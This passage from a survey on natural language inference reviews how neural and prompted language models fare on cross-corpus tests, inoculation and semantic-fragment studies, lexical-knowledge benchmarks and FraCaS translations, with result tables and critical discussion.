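| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 50.9 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 51.4 |
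| BERT | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 |

Each column heading names the training corpus and then the test corpus. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average when the test pairs came from a different corpus than the training pairs. On SICK, no model in the table did clearly better than always answering "neutral", which scores about 57%. Training on SNLI and MNLI together barely helped, with BERT reaching 59.1% on SICK.

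Comparing SNLI, MNLI and SICK roughly separates the effect of genre from that of labeling. SNLI and MNLI gave workers nearly the same instructions but use different kinds of text. SNLI and SICK both consist of descriptions of images and videos but label them differently. When trained on SNLI, BERT lost 15 points on MNLI and 34 on SICK, while the LSTM encoder lost 30 and 32. Pretraining on a large body of ordinary text seems to have prepared BERT for new genres but not for a different definition of contradiction.

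The evidence for that reading is not conclusive, because programs built SICK's pairs by editing captions, so they differ from SNLI's in more than their labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also list some randomly chosen errors. In one, a child runs over fallen leaves in the premise and lies on a leaf-covered road in the hypothesis. SICK's label is neutral, since there could be two children, but BERT trained on SNLI predicted contradiction, as an SNLI annotator probably would. The shared-scene assumption doesn't explain other errors on the list. BERT predicted neutral for "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard." HBMP predicted entailment for a pair whose premise is that a man in a purple hat isn't climbing a rocky wall and whose hypothesis is that he is. Of the five errors listed for BERT trained on SNLI and tested on SICK, two fit the shared-scene assumption and three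 do not, though five examples are too few to show how common each kind is.

### A small dose of the missing examples

If a network fails because its training data lacked some kind of example, then a few examples should fix it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, made this into a test. They take a model trained on an ordinary corpus, continue its training on a small number of pairs from the set it fails, and measure its accuracy on new pairs from both sources. They distinguish three outcomes:

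- The model does well on both. The network was able to learn the pattern, and the original corpus lacked it.
- Neither score changes. The network itself has a weakness.
- The score on the original corpus falls. The two sets conflict in some way, for example because their labels are distributed differently or because one contains artifacts that the other does not.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model, both trained on MNLI, using five of the stress tests built by Naik and colleagues. All three outcomes occurred. When the hypothesis ended in "and true is true" or "and false is not true," ESIM recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy after training on 100 extra pairs, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed high. Training on misspelled pairs or on pairs with a long addition to the premise did not help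 either model much, though ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on the long premises. On the number pairs, ESIM recovered fully after 100 examples and the attention model after 750, but both got much worse on MNLI.

The result for numbers shows how the method can mislead. A hundred examples are too few to teach a network arithmetic, but Liu and colleagues found that the networks did not need it. About 35% of the number pairs have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95% of those are neutral. A program with three rules of this kind scores above 80%. The quick recovery on "and false is not true" is also weak evidence that the networks handle negation, since a network can recover by ignoring that exact phrase. Naik and colleagues had already seen an LSTM do this and still make errors on "green is not red."

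### Semantic fragments

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, used inoculation on material much closer to FraCaS. A semantic fragment is a small part of English in which formal rules generate the sentences and determine what follows from them. Six of their eight fragments cover basic logic: negation, lists joined by "and," quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives. In one comparative problem, John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John, which leaves open whether Erik is taller than Gordon.

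The other two fragments cover monotonicity. The easier one uses five quantifiers, and the harder one uses 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses per sentence. Their rules mark each position in a sentence as upward or downward, then replace words using a small table that lists, for example, poodles as dogs and dogs as mammals. "All dogs danced" therefore entails "All poodles danced" but not "All mammals danced."

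Richardson's team trained each model on up to 3,000 pairs per fragment, which took minutes. For each amount of data, they trained many versions with different settings and kept the one with the highest average score across the fragment and the original corpus. The table gives accuracy in percent. For ESIM and the attention model, the starting scores come from versions trained on SNLI and the later scores from versions trained on MNLI.

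| Model | Logic, before | Logic, after | Monotonicity, before | Monotonicity, after | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.6 | – | 34.0 | – | – |
| Decomposable Attention | 42.1 | 71.7 | 48.4 | 93.5 | −6.7 |
| ESIM | 44.3 | 86.4 | 62.8 | 96.5 | −5.9 |
| BERT | 47.3 | 98.0 | 62.8 | 97.8 | −1.3 |

BERT's low scores before the extra training are in line with the failures on FraCaS and MED. Its scores afterward suggest that the network can represent quantifiers and comparatives. BERT already had this capacity, but training on SNLI and MNLI did not lead the model to use it.

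The attention model is the exception because it could not master the logic fragments. Richardson and colleagues attribute its failure on comparatives to its design, which ignores word order. No amount of data could teach such a model to distinguish "John is taller than Erik" from "Erik is taller than John." So the model can be at fault, but the clearest case is a kind of network that was already going out of use in 2019.

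Data generated from formal rules can also contain clues. An LSTM trained only on the hypotheses reached 57% on the monotonicity fragments and 49% on the logic fragments, well above the baseline of about 34%. These clues cannot account for a score of 98%.

### A template or a rule

A model that scores 98% on new pairs from a generator may have learned either the inference or patterns specific to that generator. Richardson and colleagues left open how far their models generalize beyond the fragments. They kept the names of people and places in the logic test pairs out of the training data, and BERT also did well on a version of the monotonicity pairs with new nouns and verbs. But networks trained on the fragments alone scored below chance on general benchmarks, even on GLUE's diagnostic set, which covers many of the same logical phenomena in real sentences.

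Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) object to inoculation on these grounds in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They argue that success on held-out pairs from the same source cannot show whether a model has learned a phenomenon or fitted a particular dataset. They therefore made the training and test pairs differ in one controlled respect at a time. To do this, they turned MNLI premises into templates, had crowd workers fill the slots, and generated hundreds of premises from each template.

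They chose two kinds of inference, dative alternation and comparison of numbers. Dative alternation is the choice between "lend Italy some land" and "lend some land to Italy," which mean the same. In a comparison of numbers, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, then it lasted more than 2 and did not last less than 5, but it may or may not have lasted 8. They sorted the premises by length and by how deeply the relevant words sit in the parse tree. Simple premises have fewer than 16 words and complex ones have more than 25.

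BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI and then on these pairs, did not generalize well in either case. For the dative, it could handle complex sentences only after training on a fairly wide variety of them. For numbers, it failed when the test pairs used a different range from the training pairs. A person who understands that 7 is more than 2 can tell that 700 is more than 200 without further training. Ordinary inoculation might have missed this failure, because its training and test pairs would have come from the same range.

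Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, ran a similar test on the inferences that matter most for FraCaS. Systematicity here means being able to apply the learned parts of an inference in any combination. They trained three neural models on some combinations of words and logical expressions and tested them on others. The models handled unseen combinations well when the test sentences had nearly the same structure as the training sentences. Accuracy fell significantly when the structure changed slightly, even though every word and phrase in the test had appeared in training.

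These results agree with those of McCoy and colleagues, whose BERT model mastered some of the HANS templates held out of training and failed completely on others. Natural logic and the provers avoid this problem because a rule for "no" applies the same way in long and short sentences, provided the parser analyzes them correctly.

More training data can remove a particular failure without teaching the network the underlying rule, and English has too many combinations of quantifiers, negations and clauses to cover one by one. Whether the data or the model is at fault is partly a matter of definition, but a network that needed examples of every structure would not be composing meanings in the sense semanticists intend, however high it scored.

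### Diagnosing a FraCaS failure

The three explanations fit different problems in the suite. If a classifier answers No to problem 141, the reason is probably a difference in labeling, and we learn almost nothing about the classifier's grasp of grammar. If it answers Yes to problem 022, assuming a shared scene cannot explain the error. The link between shared words and entailment in SNLI would produce this answer, as would the near absence of downward inferences in MNLI. The same goes for the conclusion that Mickey, a small animal, is larger than Dumbo, a large one.

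A wrong answer of that second kind is good evidence that training on SNLI or MNLI did not teach the inference. This matters because many people used these corpora to build general entailment models. The wrong answer is poor evidence that the network could not learn the inference, since BERT learned both quantifiers and comparatives from a few thousand generated pairs. However, a correct answer after training on such pairs would not prove that the network had found the general rule.

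FraCaS alone cannot show whether the training data or the model is at fault. Inoculation takes at least 100 examples in the best cases, more than the suite has on any one topic. Many of its problems are also near-copies, so a test on held-out problems would partly repeat the training problems. To find out why a model fails on the suite, a researcher has to write new problems of the same kind, train the model on some of them, and test it on sentences with a different structure.

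## Do these models have the world knowledge that inference needs?

Classifiers trained from scratch on SNLI lacked much of the everyday knowledge that its inferences need, such as the fact that Mexico and Peru are different countries. By 2019, models pretrained on ordinary text, such as BERT, had most of this word-level knowledge but still failed on inferences that depend on sentence structure.

The evidence comes mainly from tests other than FraCaS, because the FraCaS group wrote most of the necessary facts into the premises. Of the 80 quantifier problems, 24 include a sentence that links one group to another, such as "Every European is a person" or "Every Swede is a Scandinavian." Some of the premises are false, such as the claim in problems 214 and 215 that all legal authorities are law lecturers, but a system still has to accept them.

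### Unstated knowledge in FraCaS

The temporal group is the main exception. In problem 317, sixteen representatives read a report one at a time, each taking at least half a day, and the question is whether this took more than a week. Let t₁ to t₁₆ be their reading times in days.

1. Each reading took at least half a day, so each t is at least 0.5.
2. No two readings overlapped, so the time from the start of the first to the end of the last is at least t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₆.
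3. That sum is at least 16 × 0.5 = 8 days.
4. A week has seven days, so the answer is Yes.

No premise states that the lengths of separate periods add up, or that a week has seven days. A system also has to use "day" consistently. If half a day means four hours of office work, sixteen people reading in shifts around the clock could finish in 64 hours, less than three days. If they read only in office hours, they need eight working days, more than a working week.

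Other temporal problems depend on the calendar, the clock or simple sums. If APCOM signed a contract yesterday and today is Saturday, July 14, then APCOM signed it on Friday the 13th (260). Problem 307 depends on July being a month. If Smith started a report at 8 am and wrote it in two hours, then Smith had finished by 11 am (284). If a company paid mortgage interest on one building for 8 years and then on the next for more than 10, then it has paid mortgage interest for at least 15 years (319).

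A developer could write down most of these conventions as rules. Knowledge of how events cause each other is much harder to list, and the FraCaS group mostly avoided testing it. Item 276, one of the four without a question, reads "When they opened the M25, traffic increased." A reader who knows that the M25 is a motorway will conclude that opening it caused the increase. Cooper and colleagues comment that the temporal and causal meanings of "when" are often very difficult to separate.

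One quantifier problem, 069, seems to need an unstated fact, probably because of a slip in its wording. Its premises are that residents of western countries can travel freely within Europe and that residents of major western countries are residents of western countries. The question is whether residents of major western countries have the right to *live* in Europe, and the printed answer is Yes. That follows only if freedom to travel brings a right to live there, but the same step fails in problem 037, where the answer is Don't know.

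### Everyday facts and word relations in SNLI

SNLI tests world knowledge more directly, because its workers could use anything they knew. Bowman examined 100 pairs by hand and reported how his five sentence encoders did on the 49 that rely on an unstated everyday fact and on the 28 that depend on a relation between two words. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test pairs | Number | Sum of word vectors | LSTM | SPINN, parse only | SPINN, parse and LSTM | SPINN, own parser |
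|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole SNLI test set | 9,824 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Everyday fact | 49 | 59 | 65 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Word relation | 28 | 57 | 64 | 68 | 71 | 64 |

All five networks did much worse on both groups than on the whole test set. Parse trees made little difference on everyday facts, where the best network got 34 pairs right and the worst got 29.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The Wilson confidence interval for 34 out of 49 is 55% to 80%. Bowman's hundred pairs may also have been harder than average. If they were typical, the full SPINN would have needed about 95% on the other 51 pairs to reach its overall score of 82.6%, which is higher than the 89% rate at which individual annotators matched the gold label.

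Bowman's explanation is that none of the networks had a good source of everyday facts. Apart from SNLI, their only source was GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. In separate experiments, he found that similar networks could learn word relations well from data designed to teach them. But many of the word pairs in any natural test set are rare or missing in the training set.

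### Changing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) isolated this kind of knowledge in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. A synonym or a more general term should give an entailment, as when "very sad" becomes "very unhappy." A word that excludes the original should give a contradiction, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar.

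Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training set, so the models had seen all the vocabulary. A program discarded sentences in which the new word formed a very rare word pair, such as "Michael Syria," made from "Michael Jordan." Three crowd workers then judged each remaining sentence pair. The final set has 8,193 pairs, of which 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Glockner and colleagues estimated that people would score 94.1% on it, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

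They tested three networks without any added knowledge and one, KIM, that extends ESIM with word relations from WordNet. They also tried a simple set of WordNet rules that uses only the two words and ignores the rest of the sentence. For example, the rules predict contradiction if the words are opposites or belong to the same nearby category. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last row comes from the label counts.

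| System | SNLI test set | New set, trained on SNLI | New set, trained on SNLI and MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 |
| Residual-stacked encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | – |
| WordNet rules | – | 85.8 | – |
| Always contradiction | 33.0 | 87.4 | 87.4 |

The three networks without WordNet scored 22 to 33 points lower on these pairs than on SNLI's own, even though people find them easier. But most of the pairs are contradictions, so always answering contradiction would beat every system in the table. The scores therefore mostly measure how often a system notices that the new word makes the sentence false. Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main test because of this imbalance.

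The networks did well on some classes of words and very badly on others:

| Word class | Example | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | red, blue | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Numbers | five, seven | 759 | 53.5 | 75.5 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Vegetables | tomato, potato | 109 | 43.1 | 31.2 | 79.8 | 86.2 |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
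| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 70.5 |

Photo captions often mention colors but rarely planets. ESIM's accuracy on contradictions rose with the number of times a word pair had appeared in training contradictions, from 40% for pairs that had never appeared to 71% for those that had appeared one to four times and over 98% for those that had appeared at least 100 times. ESIM could therefore learn that two words exclude each other, but it needed several examples of almost every pair.

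Word vectors made the problem worse. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "Mexico" and "Peru" have similar vectors even though being in one rules out being in the other. The Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on contradictions fell from 46% to 20% as the similarity of the two words rose. The networks' high scores on synonyms are weak evidence of knowledge, since a model that answered entailment whenever two sentences were nearly identical would also get those pairs right.

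*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017), which describes KIM, reports that the model did better than ESIM in 13 of the 14 word classes. KIM still got only three of the 60 planet pairs right, although the WordNet rules got all of them, so access to a fact did not guarantee that the network would use it. WordNet also raised accuracy on SNLI's own test set by only 0.6 points, and a developer looking only at that score would have concluded that the added knowledge hardly mattered.

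Some labels also depend on SNLI's assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene, since a man could hold both a saxophone and a guitar. The labels are sometimes inconsistent too. In a premise about a market seller with "onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans, and many other things," changing the tomatoes to carrots gives a neutral pair, while changing them to pumpkins gives a contradiction.

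### What pretraining added

In *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested newer models on the same pairs. BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI, recognized 93% of the contradictions, compared with 79% for KIM and 47% for ESIM. BERT had no database of word relations, so it must have learned most of them from ordinary text.

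Li and colleagues then tested whether the models captured the direction of a relation. Champagne is a kind of wine, but wine need not be champagne, so a model should stop predicting entailment when the two sentences are swapped. Only 32 of the 982 entailments in the set hold in one direction but not the other. When the researchers swapped the sentences in those 32 pairs, BERT's accuracy fell by 97 points, as it should, while ESIM's fell by only 25. The difference is very large, though it comes from a small sample.

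WordNet still supplies some word relations that BERT misses. On a test of opposites built by Naik and colleagues, BERT scored 56% and KIM 49%, but at least one was right on 65% of the pairs. KIM tended to do better when WordNet listed the relation, as it does for "inside" and "outside." BERT handled pairs that WordNet lacks, such as "sun-lit" and "moon-lit." *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that adding word relations to BERT's attention brought it to human-level accuracy on the set by Glockner and colleagues.

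BERT also reached that level without them. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and got 92.2% with the smaller version and 94.2% with the larger, against the human estimate of 94.1%. Both models did far worse on HANS, which tests sentence structure. They scored 0.1% and 0% on examples like "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author," which does not entail "The actor helped the lawyers."

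Moving from the smaller BERT to the larger one added only two points on the single-word changes, but on HANS's non-entailed pairs it raised accuracy from 55% to 83% for lexical overlap and from 5% to 45% for constituents. Chien and Kalita conclude that understanding word meaning is the more basic skill and needs fewer layers. By 2019, then, a missing word relation was no longer a likely reason for a BERT classifier to fail a FraCaS problem.

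However, single-word changes test only a small part of world knowledge. Knowing that a kitchen is not a bathroom is easier than knowing why someone would leap from a burning car. Gajbhiye, Al Moubayed and Bradley (2021) argue in *ExBERT* that BERT often cannot recall the facts that inference requires. Their model uses BERT's word representations to look up relevant facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and then decides how much weight to give them. The model was built before researchers commonly prompted large language models to state such facts.

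### Adjectives, where composition needs facts

NatLog relied on the rule that adding an adjective makes a phrase more specific. FraCaS follows the same rule, so if many delegates obtained results, the answer to whether many obtained *interesting* results is "Don't know" (problem 040). Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, found that people often draw such inferences anyway when the adjective describes what they would expect.

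In one study, researchers took sentences from news, image captions, internet forums and fiction, inserted a common adjective before a noun, and asked three crowd workers how likely each new sentence was to be true. They kept 5,560 pairs on which at least two workers agreed. In image captions, the adjective nearly always narrowed the meaning. In forums, 36% of the adjective-noun combinations meant the same as the noun alone.

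Whether a sentence still holds after an adjective is added or removed depends on the noun and the context. People accept that someone who has a baby has a little baby, but someone who has control does not have little control. An attack that killed at least 12 civilians was a deadly attack. When told that President Obama said the *local* economy was improving, annotators did not conclude that he had said the economy was improving, because they expected a president to mean the national one.

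In about 5% of the pairs, the judgments make no sense as relations between sets. In one example, President Bush travels to Michigan to speak about the economy. Workers judged that adding "Japanese" before "economy" contradicts the original sentence, but also that "the Japanese economy" entails "the economy." Taken literally, these judgments mean that every Japanese economy is an economy and no economy is Japanese. The workers were reasoning about what a president would plausibly discuss in Michigan.

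Pavlick and Callison-Burch then trained several systems on about 4,500 such pairs and tested them on 387 others. Always answering "not entailed" scored 85%. The best system, a simple recurrent network, scored 87%, or about eight more correct answers than that baseline. An LSTM first trained on SNLI did no better. Looking up the most common label for each adjective in the training data scored 92%, close to the annotators' 93% agreement.

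The systems failed to learn even that "possible" usually preserves truth and "brown" usually does not. But the lookup ignores the noun and the context and still scores within a point of the annotators, so the test can barely measure whether a system uses world knowledge about particular situations.

Later models did much better on a related task. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence*, asked general language models of up to about 70 billion parameters questions such as whether a fake watch is still a watch. The answer can depend on the situation, since a fake crowd of paid actors is arguably a crowd but one of painted dummies is not. When a short passage made the answer clear, the largest models answered about as people did. Nearly all the models did as well on phrases absent from a huge web corpus as on common ones, so they were probably not recalling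 memorized answers.

When no passage is given, people's answers vary, and no model matched the spread of human answers on more than 75% of 798 phrases. One difficulty was that rules that usually hold can have odd exceptions. A homemade cake is a real cake, for example, but a homemade cat may not be a real cat. These models had not been fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI, and stronger models have replaced them since 2024.

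### Can a test separate language from knowledge?

Bowman describes learning common sense about the scenes in photo captions as "largely orthogonal" to learning to represent sentence meaning. If so, a test that mixes the two is hard to interpret, because a wrong answer may come from a missing fact or from a failure to combine words.

In *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018) make a similar complaint about SNLI and MNLI. Workers could write any hypothesis, so a high score doesn't show what kind of reasoning produced it. Poliak and colleagues converted 13 existing datasets into about 570,000 entailment pairs, with each dataset covering one type of inference. Some pairs depend on how a verb combines with what follows. For example, "Jo didn't remember that she ate" implies that she ate, but "Jo didn't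 remember to eat" implies that she didn't. Others concern facts about people. "Ward joined Tom in their native Perth" entails that Ward was born in Perth, while visiting a son in Bulgaria does not entail being born there.

Logic-based systems also store their grammar and inference rules separately from their facts, so a developer can add facts from WordNet and measure the effect, as Haruta and colleagues did on SICK.

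The FraCaS group doubted that anyone could cleanly separate word meaning from world knowledge. Cooper and colleagues ask whether it is a fact about the word "dancing" or about the world that dancing involves moving. Similarly, automobiles have wheels because people drive them on roads, which is a fact about the world. Yet most people would not call a similar vehicle on runners an automobile, so having wheels also seems to be part of the word's meaning. They conclude that it may be impossible to describe word meanings well enough for reasoning without including a large amount of encyclopedic knowledge. In problem 317, the fact that a week has seven days could count as either word meaning or world knowledge.

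In the same report, Ted Briscoe's chapter on word meaning suggests that knowledge might count as linguistic if it affects how words combine, and as world knowledge otherwise. The grammar of "enjoy" requires an activity, and the noun "book" supplies reading as the default because that is what books are for, so "John enjoyed the book" normally means that he enjoyed reading it. But if pages are missing and someone says "my pet goat obviously enjoyed that book," the activity is eating, which we can infer only from what we know about goats.

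Readers may also need world knowledge to work out what a sentence means. Cooper and colleagues point out that a sentence of fewer than twenty words can have thousands of possible readings once every ambiguous word and construction is counted. People rarely notice because they rule out inconsistent or implausible readings. Adding facts as premises does not remove this dependence, since a system may need those facts to read the premises correctly.

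World knowledge can also cause errors. *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (2021) includes the premise "Athena was worshiped in Athens" and the hypothesis "Athena was the goddess of Athens." The label is "not entailed," because a city can worship another city's god. But Athena was the patron goddess of Athens, so a model that relied on knowledge of Greek religion would get the pair wrong. A classifier in the usual entailment format got it right, but wrongly accepted that "Ford awarded him the medal" entails "Ford was awarded a medal," confusing the giver with the recipient.

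Schmitt and Schütze (2019) designed *SherLIiC* so that a model cannot do well just by knowing which expressions occur in similar contexts. The set has 3,985 possible inferences between relations, such as whether a country that occupies another remains there. In each one, the two relations tend to hold between the same pairs of entities in a large web corpus. The set proved hard for the entailment models of the time.

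The arguments against a sharp boundary are convincing, but a test can still control for knowledge without one, as FraCaS and HANS do. If a system fails such a problem, missing facts are an unlikely cause. A researcher could also give a model each of the 24 quantifier problems with and without the sentence that links the groups. A model that succeeds only when the sentence is present lacks the fact or does not use it, and one that fails both times probably has trouble with the inference itself.

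## Do prompted large language models do better?

Prompted large language models handle ordinary text much better than logic-based systems do, but there is little published evidence on how well they do on FraCaS. A search found no FraCaS scores for the strongest models of late 2026, and no scores by group on the whole suite for any prompted model. It did find a French benchmark that includes the whole suite and a study of seven problems in Portuguese, but the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

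### What prompting changes

A large language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. To use it for entailment, a researcher writes a prompt containing an instruction, the premises and the hypothesis, and the model generates a label. The researcher does not fine-tune the model on SNLI or MNLI first. Researchers call a prompt without worked examples zero-shot, and one with a few examples few-shot.

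Prompting removes two obstacles to testing a model on FraCaS. A classifier trained on SNLI or MNLI accepts only one premise, which rules out almost half the suite, but a prompt can include several. A prompt can also state the strict standard for entailment, whereas a classifier learns whatever standard the crowd workers applied when they labeled its training data.

Prompted models are harder to evaluate because their answers can depend on the wording of the prompt and can change from one run to the next. A model may also fail because it has not identified the task. *Lost in Inference* tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Without examples, they did poorly on SNLI, MNLI and HANS. One example raised their accuracy sharply, and the gains leveled off at around ten examples. One example is unlikely to teach a model to reason, so it probably showed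 the models what the task was.

### The whole suite in French

*COLE*, a set of 23 French tests, reports zero-shot results for 95 models. The highest FraCaS score was 66.27%, from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Always answering Yes would score about 60%, so even the best model appears to do only slightly better than that.

The table compares some of the models on FraCaS and on French versions of three other entailment tests. Scores are in percent.

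| Model | FraCaS | SICK | Third PASCAL challenge | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 60 | 57 | 51 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 80 | 83 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 62 | 76 | 83 | 76 |
| o1 | 45 | 84 | 87 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 80 | 83 | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 75 | 84 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion parameters | 61 | 29 | 51 | 33 |

The larger models did very well on the PASCAL problems, which come from ordinary text. NatLog, the natural logic system, scored 59% on the English originals of those problems. On SICK, the best of the larger models roughly matched the 81% to 82% that logic-based systems reached in English. On MNLI, the larger models scored below the 84% that BERT reached in English after fine-tuning, perhaps because a prompted model has not learned the annotators' habits.

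The FraCaS column is hard to believe. The smallest model in the table did no better than chance on MNLI, yet it answered only one fewer FraCaS problem correctly than Claude Opus 4. GPT-5, o1 and Grok 4 scored far lower on FraCaS than they would have by always answering Yes.

Some of the weaker models evidently gave the same answer every time. Four open-weight models scored exactly 60.30%, four others exactly 29.25%, and two more exactly 9.85%. If the test had 335 scored problems, those scores correspond to 202, 98 and 33 correct answers, which almost exactly match the 203 yes, 98 unknown and 33 no labels in MacCartney's file. A score near 60% is therefore not evidence of inference, since a model could get it by always answering yes.

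*COLE* takes the low scores as a sign that models trained to reason at length before answering still struggle with structured logic. The way the benchmark presented the problems could also be responsible. It classifies FraCaS as a sentence-pair test, although 154 of the 346 problems have more than one premise. If each prompt contained only one premise, a perfect reasoner would be right on the 183 single-premise problems with a definite label and on the 38 multi-premise problems whose answer is "Don't know" anyway. It would miss most of the rest because it wouldn't have the premises it needed. Its score would be about 221 out of 334, or 66%, almost exactly the best score.

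This is conjecture, and the match may be a coincidence. It would not explain why GPT-5 scored 22 points below GPT-4o-mini. But it shows how a detail of the prompt could lower every model's score, however well the model reasons. The benchmark's documentation is also careless, since it cites an unrelated French news corpus called FRACAS as the source of the test.

*COLE* does not report FraCaS scores by group. Its closest equivalent to a quantifier score is the GQNLI test, which has 30 problems machine-translated from English. GPT-4.1 got 21 right, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 got 18 each. The 95% interval for 21 out of 30 is 52% to 83%, which is too wide for a useful comparison with the 92% that the logic-based system of Haruta and colleagues scored on FraCaS quantifiers.

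### Seven problems in Portuguese

In *Textual Inference in Portuguese* (2026), Avais, de Paiva and Real asked whether a Portuguese FraCaS would still be worth making if chatbots could already solve the problems. In August 2025 they tested the free versions of ChatGPT, the Brazilian chatbot Maritalk, and Evaristo, a chatbot for European Portuguese then in beta. They translated seven problems and gave each chatbot every problem ten times. Their prompt defined Yes, No and Unknown by the strict standard.

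The table shows how many of the ten answers were right.

| Problem | Question | Answer | ChatGPT | Maritalk | Evaristo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 006 | No great tenors are modest. Are there any who are? | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 035 | Do all Europeans have the right to live in Europe? | Don't know | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 050 | Can every resident of North America travel freely within Europe? | Don't know | 0 | 10 | 0 |
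| 096 | The Ancient Greeks were all noted philosophers. Was every one? | Yes | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 137 | Do most companies that own a computer have a service contract for it? | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 211 | Is Dumbo, a small elephant, a small animal? | No | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 223 | One computer is faster than another, but slow. Is the other fast? | No | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| All | | | 55 of 70 | 29 of 70 | 28 of 70 |

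ChatGPT's most frequent answer was right on six of the seven problems. Avais and colleagues credit Maritalk and Evaristo with four each, but the individual runs they report support fewer. Maritalk's perfect scores on problems 035 and 050 mean little, because it answered Unknown in 54 of its 70 runs. Evaristo never answered Unknown.

Of ChatGPT's 15 wrong answers, 14 were on the two problems whose correct answer is Don't know. The clearest failure was on problem 050, where ChatGPT answered No all ten times. The premises establish that Canadian residents can travel freely within Europe, but not whether other residents of North America can.

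Avais and colleagues suggest that world knowledge could have played a role. Some people who live in North America need a visa to enter Europe, so No is the right answer if one ignores the premises. ChatGPT's mistakes on problem 035 fit the same explanation, since its four wrong answers were all Yes and most people would agree that Europeans have the right to live in Europe.

The explanation is a conjecture, since it rests on two problems and nobody tested it directly. Alternatively, the prompt may have been confusing. It began by asking whether the hypothesis follows logically from the premise, and the natural answer for problem 050 is "no." But that would not explain problem 035, where the hypothesis doesn't follow either and ChatGPT never answered No.

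Translation made at least two of the problems easier. In Portuguese, the premise of problem 006 is that there are no modest great tenors, and the question is the same sentence without the "no." Maritalk and Evaristo still missed it every time. Problem 137 was written to test how a system interprets "it," but the Portuguese question is only whether most companies that have a computer have service contracts. ChatGPT's ten correct answers are therefore weak evidence that it can interpret the pronoun.

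Avais and colleagues conclude that chatbots are not yet a reliable substitute for a carefully translated test. Their data support this for Maritalk and Evaristo. ChatGPT's score of six out of seven has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 97%, which is too wide to tell whether it would do well or badly on the whole suite. Results from a free chatbot in August 2025 also can't be generalized to the strongest models of late 2026.

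### Asking a model for logical formulas

A language model can also do the parser's job in a logic-based system, translating sentences into formulas for a theorem prover. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) tries this with Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model chosen largely because its code and training data are public. The test items come from the CURRICULUM benchmark rather than FraCaS, though they resemble FraCaS problems. CURRICULUM reuses existing data, including semantic fragments from Richardson and colleagues, monotonicity pairs from Yanaka and colleagues, and word-replacement pairs from Glockner and colleagues.

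They tried three kinds of prompt:

1. The model gives a label directly.
2. The model first writes first-order formulas for the premise and the hypothesis, then sees its formulas along with the sentences and gives a label.
3. The model does the same but also writes formulas for relevant world knowledge.

For the second and third kinds, Noble and colleagues also gave the formulas to Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, and labeled each pair by what it could prove, as ccg2lambda does.

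Each score in the table is the average of the accuracies on each label, in percent, so a system that always gave the same answer would get the score in the second column. The last two items have only two labels.

| Items | Same answer every time | Label only | Formulas first | Formulas and world knowledge | Prover, formulas | Prover, formulas and world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | 33 | 53 | 61 | 55 | 36 | 33 |
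| Conditionals | 33 | 33 | 58 | 34 | 70 | 62 |
| Negation | 33 | 17 | 50 | 25 | 66 | 66 |
| Quantifiers | 33 | 57 | 61 | 35 | 62 | 63 |
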